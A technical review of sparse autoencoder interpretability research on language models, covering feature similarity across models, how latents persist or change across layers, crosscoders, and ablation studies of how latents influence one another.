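Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries from different models and found the greatest similarity between middle layers. Because two dictionaries list their latents in different orders, the researchers ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded pairs that responded to punctuation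 or spaces, pairs with no top-activating word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

They scored the remaining pairs in two ways. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) keeps the main directions of variation in each dictionary, finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best across the pairs, and averages those correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) measures whether latents that are far apart in one dictionary have partners that are far apart in the other. The baseline for both is the score after pairing the same latents at random.

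Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, both near the middle of their models, had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Their RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The dictionaries are therefore much more similar than expected by chance, but the distances between latents match only loosely. Scores were lower for early and late layers, and comparisons involving layer 0 were not statistically significant.

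Two dictionaries can have a high SVCCA score but different overall shapes. Stretching one of them along some of its axes doesn't change the correlations between matching directions, so the two could score close to 1 with very different eigenvalue slopes. The result therefore doesn't show that the steep slope at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B also appears in the larger model.

The filtering also leaves fewer pairs for some layers than for others. In a comparison of Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, 2,636 to 4,650 pairs remained for each combination involving layer 6, 10 or 12 of Gemma 1 2B, but only 1,266 to 1,883 remained for each combination involving its last layer. The scores for late layers are therefore based on a smaller part of the dictionary.

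As a check, Lan and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m with others trained on a copy of the model with random weights. The similarity was very low, which suggests the scores reflect something the models learned and not just the statistics of the text. But only about 1% of pairs remained after filtering.

The scores also vary widely between autoencoders for the same model. Two sets trained on Pythia-70m from different random starting points had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers, while a dictionary compared with itself scores 1. Lan and colleagues trained these sets on 100 million tokens, against about 8 billion for the public Pythia set, and they attribute some of the inconsistency to the smaller amount of training data. When they compared one of their sets with the public one, they found some similarity at layers 1, 3 and 5 but almost none at layers 2 and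 4. Since both sets describe the same model, differences in these scores between layers can come entirely from the autoencoders.

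## What happens to features from one layer to the next?

The residual stream carries earlier contributions forward, which suggests that most latents at one layer will have a counterpart at the next. Studies of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B have reached different conclusions about whether late layers mostly replace the features they receive or mostly pass them on, partly because the researchers link latents across layers in different ways.

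Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each layer, so they have to search for each latent's counterpart in the next layer. They can run text through the model and correlate the latents' activity, or compare decoder directions, which requires no text. Alternatively, they can train one dictionary on several layers, so that those layers share the same latents.

### Correlated latents in GPT-2 small

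Balcells and colleagues correlated the activity of latents across layers, using Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which have 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers. Each autoencoder takes the residual stream just before its layer as input, so the first one receives only the embeddings. For every pair of latents in adjacent layers, they calculated Jaccard similarity, necessity, sufficiency and Pearson correlation over 10 million tokens. Pearson correlation uses the strength of each activation, while the other three use only whether a latent is active.

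Balcells and colleagues described a latent as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent in the next layer. They said a latent "disappears" if it has no such match in the next layer and "appears" if it has none in the previous layer. By this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to about 80% in the later layers. One latent that persisted, for the word "panic", had counterparts at each of the first six layers. They suggest that the early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops from the residual stream.

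### How much of the turnover is real?

A correlation of 0.95 is a strict threshold for matching latents. Suppose a rare latent at one layer always fires at the same strength, and a latent at the next layer fires at that strength on only a fraction $q$ of the same tokens. Their correlation is about $\sqrt{q}$, so the second latent must fire on at least 90% of the first one's tokens to count as a match. If a latent splits into two that each cover half of its tokens, both correlations are about 0.71. The study would count this as one disappearance and two appearances, although the model may only be distinguishing more finely among the same tokens.

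In one published pair, a layer 8 latent for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a layer 9 latent for phone numbers. With a threshold of 0.8, the first latent would count as persisting. Lowering the threshold can only reduce turnover, but Balcells and colleagues report turnover by layer only at 0.95, so it is unclear whether turnover would still rise in later layers at a lower threshold.

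They chose the 0.95 threshold by having an experimenter judge whether pairs of latents seemed equivalent in meaning, based on descriptions written by GPT-3.5. These descriptions are often inaccurate. For example, two latents in layers 0 and 1 both respond to the word "pad" and have a correlation of 0.99, but GPT-3.5 described one as being about cushioning and the other as being about flat objects. Such errors make matching latents look different, which would tend to push the threshold too high.

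A latent could also seem to disappear because the next autoencoder fails to represent its feature. In that case, the feature should show up in that autoencoder's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues projected this error onto the decoder directions of latents that had disappeared and found no sign of the missing features. They conclude that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged. But the test would miss a feature that the next autoencoder reconstructs with a different combination of latents, since that feature would leave no error. The test also covered only latents whose necessity was below 0.4 for every latent in the next layer, which would exclude many latents that fall just short of a 0.95 correlation.

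The study lacks a comparison between two autoencoders trained on the same layer, which also differ from each other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some idea of how large this effect might be. It compares dictionaries of equal width for the same model, trained to different levels of sparsity, and counts two latents as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

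| Latents in each dictionary | Active latents per token in the two dictionaries | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 and 128 | 76% |
| 4,096 | 32 and 128 | 72% |
| 32,768 | 64 and 128 | 50% |

A quarter to a half of the latents would therefore seem to disappear between two dictionaries for the same model. These percentages don't transfer directly to GPT-2 small, because the matching rule is different and the difference in sparsity probably adds to the mismatch. But they show how much the missing same-layer comparison could matter. If two autoencoders trained on the same layer matched on 50% of their latents, and autoencoders trained on different layers matched on 40%, then 80% of the features would have persisted, assuming the two sources of mismatch are independent. With a 20% match across layers, only 40% would have persisted.

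Separate training could therefore explain most of the turnover in the early layers of GPT-2 small. It is less likely to explain all the increase in the later layers, unless autoencoders are also much less reproducible there.

### Splits, merges and logic gates

Latents that do not pass unchanged from one layer to the next may still have recognisable sources. Balcells and colleagues looked for latents with exactly two upstream neighbours whose necessity was at least 0.999. For example, a layer 2 latent for Estonia fires almost only when two layer 1 latents for places in the Baltic region are both active, which resembles an AND gate. Sufficiency identifies links that resemble OR gates. For instance, either of two layer 1 latents for current states of affairs is almost always enough to predict a layer 2 latent for the word "currently".

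These measures test only one of the two conditions a gate requires. High necessity means that the Estonia latent seldom fires without the other two, but the other two could fire together on "Latvia" without it. The "currently" latent could also fire when neither of its upstream latents does. Balcells and colleagues do not report how common such links are at each depth, and all of their examples come from layers 0 to 4.

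The researchers looked for larger families by running the Louvain and Leiden community-detection algorithms on graphs of all 12 layers, with edges only between adjacent layers. The simplest communities are chains with one latent per layer, all responding to much the same tokens. In others, a broad latent is followed by narrower ones. For example, a layer 2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, and a layer 4 latent in the same community responds only to evidence in court. One community combines two unrelated names, Allen and Adams, so latents in the same community don't always share a meaning.

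Ordinary modularity also fits this graph poorly. When it estimates how many edges to expect by chance, it allows for edges within a layer or between distant layers, which this graph cannot have. It therefore underestimates how many edges to expect between adjacent layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that a specialised algorithm might find better communities.

They checked whether correlated latents affect one another by ablating the upstream latent. To keep the autoencoder's errors out of the result, they added back its original reconstruction error before running the next layer. For each similarity measure, they tested roughly 1,100 pairs, with about 10 from each of 10 similarity ranges at each of the 11 steps between layers. The average effect on the downstream latent grew with similarity, but the relationship was weak, especially for Jaccard. The test can miss real causes, because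 ablating one upstream latent may have no effect if another can also activate the downstream one.

### Tracing latents by direction

Balcells and colleagues got unpromising early results from comparing decoder directions, but Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found the comparison more useful in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They worked backwards through Gemma 2 2B, mainly with Gemma Scope autoencoders of about 16,000 latents. For each active latent in the residual stream after a layer, they found the latent with the most similar direction at three earlier points: the stream before that layer, the output of its attention block and the output of its MLP block. They checked which of the three matches were active on the same token.

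If only the match in the earlier stream is active, the feature probably existed already. If only the MLP match is active, the MLP block may have just added it. One latent for particle physics traces back to a layer 7 latent that the MLP block seems to have added. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a latent in that layer's MLP output, but only 0.3 with its closest match in the stream before the layer.

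Laptev and colleagues sampled 5,000 tokens from web pages, children's stories, Python code and mathematical text. In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active match. The proportions were steadier from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of latents had an active match only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer seemed to come from the MLP block alone. The researchers conclude that later layers form fewer new features. They found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, with boundaries after layers 8 and 16.

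The two studies count different things, which may explain why this result differs from the 80% turnover in the later layers of GPT-2 small. Balcells and colleagues give each latent equal weight, while Laptev and colleagues count latents that are active on sampled tokens, so they count a frequently active latent many times. Laptev and colleagues' method also lets several latents share one predecessor. If a general latent splits into narrower ones, each can be traced back to it, but under the 0.95 rule they would all count as new. Late layers could therefore refine existing features a great deal while adding few new ones. GPT-2 small also has fewer than half as many layers as Gemma 2 2B, so each step covers a larger share of the model.

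The late decline in new features is also uncertain. In Gemma, the largest group overall is latents with no active match, which Laptev and colleagues attribute to sporadic firing or matching errors. A latent's apparent origin also varies from token to token. Of the latents that seemed to come only from the earlier stream on one token, 72% had no active match on some other token. The method sets no minimum similarity, so a poor match counts if it is active. It may also have missed features from attention in Gemma, because the researchers had to train their own attention autoencoders and suspect these were not good enough.

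An intervention at layers 6, 12 and 18 gives the matches some support. Removing the predecessor with the most similar direction switched off the later latent more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. But when a latent had several active predecessors, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off.

Latents with very similar directions at neighbouring layers tend to keep their meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically written descriptions of matched latents at layers 5 and 6, and found an average similarity of 0.68 for the closest matches and 0.16 for the weakest. Nearly all of the closest matches were single-token latents, for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott". A high persistence rate may therefore reflect latents for individual words more than those that depend on context.

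In Geneformer, the model of gene activity, latents persisted much less often. Kendiukhov found that only 2 to 3% of latents had a decoder match at the adjacent layer, and no layer 0 latent lasted beyond layer 11. Among layer 0 latents, 3.7% of the longer-lasting ones had a known biological theme, compared with 59.6% of those that lasted three layers or fewer.

### One dictionary for several layers

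Training one autoencoder on several layers removes the need to match latents from separately trained ones. *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* (Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari, 2024) grouped the first 11 of Pythia-160m's 12 layers by the angles between their activations, then trained one autoencoder per group. The paper left out the last layer because its activations pointed in very different directions from the rest. With one to five groups, the shared autoencoders reconstructed the activations only slightly less well than separate autoencoders for each layer, and human judges found their latents about as interpretable.

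Each dictionary had about 6,100 latents, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. If the 11 layers had nothing in common, a single dictionary for all of them would have only about 560 latents for each layer and would probably give much worse reconstruction. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to share many directions. But good reconstruction doesn't show that the same latent stays active from layer to layer on the same token.

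Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained a single TopK autoencoder on residual stream activations from all layers of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. They mainly studied five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 32 active latents per token at each layer. Because the residual stream preserves information, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

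To measure this, they asked how each latent's activity on a token is distributed over the layers. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the share of its activity at that layer is

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})} .$$

The variance of $L$ is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Write $v_{j,t}$ for this variance on a single token, $v_j$ for the variance when all of the latent's tokens are pooled, and $v$ for the variance over all latents and tokens together. With bars for averages, the study's two ratios are

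$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\overline{v_j}}{v}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{\overline{v_{j,t}}}{\overline{v_j}} .$$

Suppose a latent is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 4 on the other half. Its pooled variance is 1, but its variance on any single token is 0, so it contributes nothing to the numerator of $R_{\text{token}}$. If it were equally active at both layers on every token, both variances would be 1.

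The pooled ratio was between 54% and 88%, while the single-token ratio was about 1% to 10%. Lawson and colleagues conclude that a latent is often active at just one layer for a given token, but that the layer varies between tokens. On this evidence, a feature does not have a fixed layer, so a method that looks for its counterpart at the next layer may find one on some tokens but not others.

The single-token ratio doesn't by itself mean that latents are active at only one layer, especially in deeper models. If activity is spread evenly across 24 layers, the total variance is about 48. With a pooled ratio of 80%, a single-token ratio of 1% then corresponds to equal activity at two or three neighbouring layers, and a ratio of 10% corresponds to nearly seven. The more direct evidence for activity at a single layer comes from plots for one short prompt.

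A latent can also switch off while its feature stays in the residual stream. Activations grow with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled them to a common size before encoding them. A feature whose contribution stays the same size would therefore look weaker at later layers, and newer features could push its latent out of the top 32 latents.

Alternatively, the dictionary might contain a separate copy of each latent for each layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for pairs of latents with nearly the same decoder direction and found few compared with an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies. This makes simple duplication unlikely, but the comparison would not detect copies whose directions had changed substantially between layers.

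To allow for such changes, they repeated the analysis on three of the models with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that makes each layer's activations more like those of the last layer. They expected this to make latents active at more layers. The single-token spread increased, but the pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41%.

The pooled ratio broadly increases with model size, which fits the same study's finding that activations at neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models. The entropy of the distribution over layers also rises slightly, but the share of layers at which a latent fires on at least 0.1% of tokens does not increase. The trend therefore depends on whether one measures how widely a latent's activity is spread across layers or counts the layers that pass a cut-off.

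### Training layers to match

A crosscoder also shares latents between layers, but it reads all the layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a note that they describe as preliminary. In the general form,

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b^{\ell} .$$

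Each crosscoder latent has one activation per token and a separate decoder direction for each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this removes duplicate latents for features that persist. The design therefore assumes some redundancy between layers, and it cannot show a latent switching on at one layer and off at another for a particular token. Lawson and colleagues rejected a similar approach for this reason.

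Researchers can still look at the size of a latent's decoder direction at each layer, but this can be misleading. *fmxcoders* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't stop a latent from depending on a single layer. It reports that standard crosscoders spread their decoder weights evenly over the layers, yet one or two layers on average effectively determine whether a latent is active. A latent may detect something at layer 5 and only help predict the activations at other layers.

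The proposed remedy hides each layer's activations at random during training but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct them. This favours latents that can draw on several layers, and the effect is stronger when layers are hidden more often. The amount of sharing in the finished dictionary therefore depends partly on how often the researcher chooses to hide layers. Reconstruction accuracy can also vary with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) adds a penalty on interactions between latents, and all of its crosscoders reconstructed deeper layers less accurately.

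In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train neighbouring dictionaries to correspond. The latents at one layer predict the next layer's activation, and the next layer's encoder turns that prediction into latents. Training reduces the difference between these latents and those from the real activation, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time.

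Kaneko and colleagues measured correspondence by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the encoder weights of every latent at the next layer. The top-five ratio is the share of a latent's total connection strength, ignoring sign, that goes to its five strongest targets. The effective number of targets takes all the connections into account. For GPT-2 small, the averages were:

| Method | Top-five ratio | Effective number of targets |
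|---|---|---|
| One encoder shared by all layers, with separate decoders | 0.185 | 56.3 |
| Separate L1 autoencoders | 0.206 | 51.2 |
| Separate TopK autoencoders | 0.245 | 38.9 |
| Crosscoder | 0.345 | 25.6 |
| Sparse-to-Sparse | 0.495 | 16.2 |

Sparse-to-Sparse also had the most concentrated connections in the other seven models. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with what they trained the dictionaries to do, and treat interventions on the model as more independent evidence. In seven of the eight models, ablating Sparse-to-Sparse's most active latents changed the output more than ablating those of the strongest competing method. This suggests that the latents matter to the output but doesn't confirm the links between them.

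All five rows in the table describe the same language model, yet the highest top-five ratio is more than double the lowest. The way researchers train the dictionaries therefore strongly affects how neatly one layer's latents map onto the next's. Sharing an encoder across layers did not make the mapping neater, even though it gives each latent the same index at every layer.

In GPT-2 large, Kaneko and colleagues followed chains of these links and found the same kinds of change as Balcells and colleagues. A latent for positive evaluations kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a latent for speech split into separate latents for content and attribution. The published ratios average over all pairs of neighbouring layers, so they don't show where in a model such changes are most common. Kaneko and colleagues also caution that using the same number of active latents at every layer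 may leave too few for the later layers.

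## Does the causal effect of features on one another change with depth?

Researchers who intervene on latents mostly find that removing an early one disrupts the layers that follow, while removing a late one changes the model's output more directly. Some of this pattern would appear in any deep network, because early latents have more layers after them. There is much less evidence on whether latents depend on one another more densely at some depths than at others. That evidence comes mainly from a four-layer toy model and three layers of GPT-2 small, and the results vary with the type of autoencoder.

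### Testing influence by intervention

Two latents at different layers can fire together without the earlier one affecting the later one. For example, "Paris" latents at layers 4 and 9 might both respond to the word "Paris", but the later one might read a part of the residual stream that the earlier one's decoder direction does not cover. Their activity would be almost perfectly correlated, yet removing the layer 4 latent would leave the layer 9 latent unchanged. The evidence for co-firing lobes and clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B consists only of counts, with no interventions to test whether the groups affect the models' computation.

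Researchers ablate a latent with activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $w_i$ by replacing the stream $x$ with $x - f_i w_i$ and running the remaining layers. They amplify it by raising $f_i$ instead. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the latent for a given text. It can miss the latent's influence if another latent supplies the same information, which may be one reason Balcells and colleagues found only a weak link between correlation and the effect of ablation. Amplification tests whether the latent can produce an effect on text where the latent is normally weak or inactive, but a large increase may push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces.

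The result also depends on what the researchers measure after they intervene on a latent. If a later latent's activation changes, that is evidence that the first latent influences it. Most of the experiments below instead measure the next-token prediction, and a change there shows only that the first latent affects the output, directly or indirectly.

### Modules built from a few prompts

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (ACL, July 2026) uses co-firing to find groups of latents and then intervenes on them. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by three completed examples for other countries. At each layer, they kept every latent that ranked among the five most active on at least one token. They linked latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated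 above 0.9. They then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus and treated each connected group of the remaining latents as a module.

If two latents fire only on the token "China" in a short prompt, their correlation over that prompt is exactly 1, even if they behave differently in other texts. The modules therefore partly group latents by the position at which they fire, and only the interventions can show whether a module is related to China.

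For most prompts, two or three modules affected the prediction much more than the rest. The researchers measured this with KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The model initially gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the researchers ablated the China module, its top predictions were the capitals Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). After they ablated the capital-city module instead, "the" came first at 12%, followed by "China" and "Beijing" at 6 to 7% each.

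To steer the model, they asked differently worded questions without examples. They ablated a module for something in the question and amplified a module for something else. When they replaced China with Nigeria in this way and asked about China's language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%, followed by Yoruba and the beginning of "Hausa". They tried every such replacement for ten countries, eleven English words and eight verbs, and counted how often the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified module:

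| What the researchers replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as China | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as capital city | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The average for verb relations combines very different results. Steering towards "give the first letter" worked 81% of the time, while steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. The researchers suggest that attention heads may capture these relations better, and that synonyms and antonyms have no single correct answer for a module to promote.

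Whole modules did better than single latents, but not by much. Using only the most influential latent for each concept and relation still succeeded in 83% of country replacements, 83% of relation replacements and 75% of combined ones. Ablating country-fact modules left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation. The verb modules were less specific, and ablating them lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

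The researchers picked the modules by hand, partly by looking for those whose ablation changed the answer in a fitting way, so these success rates do not apply to an arbitrary module. For translation and verbs, they merged several modules because no single one was enough.

### Where concept and relation modules sit

Eight of the ten country modules began in the first layer, as did every module for a word or verb. Some, such as those for China and "love", extended through nearly all 26 layers, while those for Nigeria and "red" were mostly in the early and middle layers. Most relation modules covered only the last quarter to half of the model. Modules for verb changes started earlier but had more latents in later layers.

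The concept modules unsurprisingly start early, because the residual stream holds a word's embedding from the beginning. The late position of the relation modules is harder to explain, since the prompts also contain words such as "capital" and "language". The model may first identify the country and only later determine which fact about it to give. But the procedure could also favour late modules for relations, because the researchers selected modules for their effect on the output, and late latents affect the output more directly. The researchers also removed every latent that fires on more than 1% of tokens, which could hide an early stage that relies on such latents.

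The strength of a latent's effect on the prediction does not change with depth in a consistent way. The researchers ablated each latent separately and plotted its effect by layer. Later latents had stronger effects in the relation modules for country facts, past tense and first letters, while earlier latents had stronger effects in those for translation languages and capitalisation. The concept modules showed no common trend.

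The experiments also don't test whether a module's early latents drive its later ones. The researchers ablated all of a module's latents together, which shows only that the group affects the answer. One could test this by ablating only the China latents in layers 0 to 5 and checking whether the later China latents still fire.

The results come mainly from one model, with additional country-fact results from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers also tried the translation task with transcoders and succeeded in about 27% of cases. Whether the model can be steered this way therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

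### Removing latents for single words

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports the broadest set of ablations, covering every layer of five models, but only for latents that each respond to one word or its close variants. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these latents are in layer 0, so they are a poor sample of what deeper layers represent.

To find these latents for the ablations, the researchers compared decoder directions with the model's token embeddings and chose latents that matched one token much better than any other. They removed each latent wherever it fired in 4,096 short passages and recorded the change in the matching token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). For comparison, they removed other latents with similar activation strength.

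Removing a single-token latent lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing a comparison latent at 178 of 208 layers tested, counting each pairing of a model with a set of autoencoders separately. The effect grew with depth. The researchers also measured disruption to later layers using the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding to the residual stream partway through. The last column divides the total disruption from the first quarter of the layers by the total from the last quarter:

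| Model and autoencoders | Logit change, first quarter of layers | Logit change, last quarter | Disruption of later layers, early compared with late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 16 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 times |

A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

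"Necessary" is a strong word for the early effects. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.020 in a token's logit reduces its odds by 2%, while a fall of 0.262 reduces them by 23%. With over 200 tests and many positions per latent, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

Part of the growth with depth also comes from how the latents were selected. The researchers chose latents whose directions resemble a token's embedding, and in GPT-2 small, 89% of single-token latents also aligned most closely with the same token in the unembedding. Near the end of the model, removing such a direction lowers that token's score almost automatically. To control for this, the researchers compared single-token latents with others equally well aligned with an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. This supports a real effect of single-token latents,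 but it does not show how much of the trend across layers comes from alignment.

The finding that removing early latents causes more disruption has a similar problem. In a 26-layer model, a latent in the first six layers has an average of 22.5 layers after it, while one in the last six has 2.5. If the total adds up the disruption at each later layer, early latents would score nine times as high as late ones even if every latent disrupted each later layer equally. Only the BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B show a ratio above nine. Dividing by the number of remaining layers would give a fairer comparison, and early latents might then no longer score higher in the other three rows.

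The results also differ between families of autoencoders:

| Autoencoders | Model | Layers with a significant logit loss | Layers where removal changed a later layer | Latents whose token kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 3 1B | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
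| BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| BatchTopK | Gemma 3 1B | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| Llama Scope | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

The last column gives the share of latents whose token stayed within about twice its original rank in the logit lens at the same layer. A high share suggests that other latents carry the same information. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the removals that affected later layers were in layers 0 to 9.

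No model in the table appears with both Llama Scope and another autoencoder family, although the abstract presents the contrast with Llama Scope as a difference on the same base model. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the Llama models themselves. The comparison within the Gemma models is cleaner because it uses two kinds of autoencoder on the same activations. For 627 matched tokens, BatchTopK latents affected later layers more than Gemma Scope latents did. The measured effect of one word's latent at a given layer can therefore depend on the autoencoder family.

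### How many connections does a layer need?

A latent can affect a later one through a connection that isn't important to the model's predictions. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) measured what they call interaction sparsity, the number of connections between two neighbouring autoencoders needed to preserve the model's predictions.

They first score every connection with integrated gradients, which gradually raises the upstream latents from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on a downstream latent along the way. The researchers then keep only the $n$ strongest connections, calculate the downstream latents from those, and run the rest of the model. They repeat this for different values of $n$ and plot the KL divergence from the original predictions against $n$. The SCALAR score is the area under that curve, so a lower score means that fewer connections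 are enough to approximate the original predictions. For example, if two layers each have 100 possible connections, and the divergence falls close to zero after 10 connections at one layer and after 80 at the other, the first layer will have a much lower score.

The toy model has four layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and 216,000 parameters. Fillingham and colleagues trained it on Shakespeare's plays, one character at a time. With ordinary TopK autoencoders, the scores were as follows, in thousands:

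| What lies between the two autoencoders | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP only | 1 | 56 | 157 | 135 |
| MLP only, compared with the unpruned reconstruction | 9 | 42 | 103 | 39 |
| MLP plus the stream that bypasses it | 108 | 131 | 243 | 184 |
| The whole layer, including attention | 374 | 262 | 337 | 188 |

The standard score also counts reconstruction error. If two autoencoders reconstruct the activations badly, the predictions will differ from the original model's even with every connection in place. The second row therefore uses the unpruned reconstruction as the baseline, which lowers the score at the last layer from 135,000 to 39,000. Much of the original score there seems to reflect reconstruction error rather than a need for many connections.

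Layer 2 has the highest score in the first three rows, but layer 0 has the highest when attention is included. The toy model therefore has no single depth at which latents depend on one another most.

Fillingham and colleagues also tested the MLP block, including the bypass, at three layers of GPT-2 small. With TopK autoencoders, the scores were 6.1 million at layer 1, 8.3 million at layer 6 and 6.6 million at layer 11, which would fit denser interactions in the middle layer. But with their own Staircase autoencoders, the scores were highest at the last layer (6.5, 9.0 and 10.3 million). Both sets of scores came from the same language model, and within each autoencoder type the number of possible connections was the same at all three layers. The measurements used only three prompts, so even the TopK peak is tentative.

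The Staircase design gives each layer access to the latents of all earlier layers, plus a new set of its own. This is meant to let a feature that spans several layers keep the same latent, instead of appearing as many connections between separate dictionaries. In the toy model, Staircase autoencoders had a total score across whole layers that was 63% lower than TopK's when the researchers divided each score by the number of possible connections (the relative score), but 29% higher when they did not. At the last layer, a Staircase pair has 20 times as many possible connections as a TopK pair, so its relative score can look good even when it needs more connections. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive latents can improve the relative score.

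They also tested Jacobian autoencoders, whose training penalises the effect of small changes in upstream latents on downstream ones. Across the toy model's MLPs, these autoencoders lowered the total score by 9%, doing better than TopK at layers 1 and 2 but worse at layers 0 and 3. The researchers suggest they may not have found the right penalty strength, or that the first and last layers may be harder to describe with few connections.

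Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs also map connections between latents across layers, usually to explain a particular behaviour or response. The density of these connections can also come from the dictionary. Fillingham and colleagues give an example of a circuit that would score badly on SCALAR, in which several latents for plural nouns at different layers have many connections to one another. Attribution graphs can contain hundreds of densely connected nodes, which is one reason why *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups latents into modules automatically. One circuit is weak evidence about how connections change with depth in general, because the number of edges at each layer depends on the prompt and on the rule for dropping weak connections. A depth comparison would need many prompts and the same rule at every layer.

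### Latents that meet at the same neuron

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* measures how latents interact at MLP neurons in a small story-writing model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has four layers. At each neuron and token, the researchers identify the dominant latent, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. They count the contribution of every other latent as an interaction with it. For a non-dominant latent $j$ at neuron $k$, the measure is

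$$I_{j,k} = \frac{\|W_{\text{out},k}\|}{N}\,\left|u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}\,w_j)_k\right| ,$$

where $u_j$ is the latent's activation, $w_j$ its decoder direction, and $W_{\text{in}}$ the MLP's input weights. $\|W_{\text{out},k}\|$ is the size of the neuron's output weights, and $N$ adjusts for the size of the residual stream at that layer.

This measure also counts contributions that only add together. Suppose a neuron outputs its input whenever that input is positive, and two latents contribute 2 and 1. The output is 3, the sum of their separate effects, but the measure still counts the smaller contribution as an interaction. The researchers therefore also calculated Shapley–Taylor indices, which separate joint effects from individual ones but take much longer to compute. Ablations based on the two measures gave similar results.

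In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent's share of the total size of the contributions to a neuron averaged 30%. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction loss. In the second layer, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron preserved 10% of the crosscoder's performance with no penalty and 63% with a moderate one. A stronger penalty halved the performance of the full reconstruction at that layer.

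Much of the mixing at these neurons therefore seems to depend on how the crosscoder divides the activations into latents. The researchers repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Each neuron in that model carries a sine and a cosine component of the numbers, and the calculation requires both. When the penalty pushed the dominant latent's share above 60%, the reconstruction broke down. Interactions thus seem more essential to the arithmetic model than to the story model, though this compares two tasks and architectures rather than two depths.

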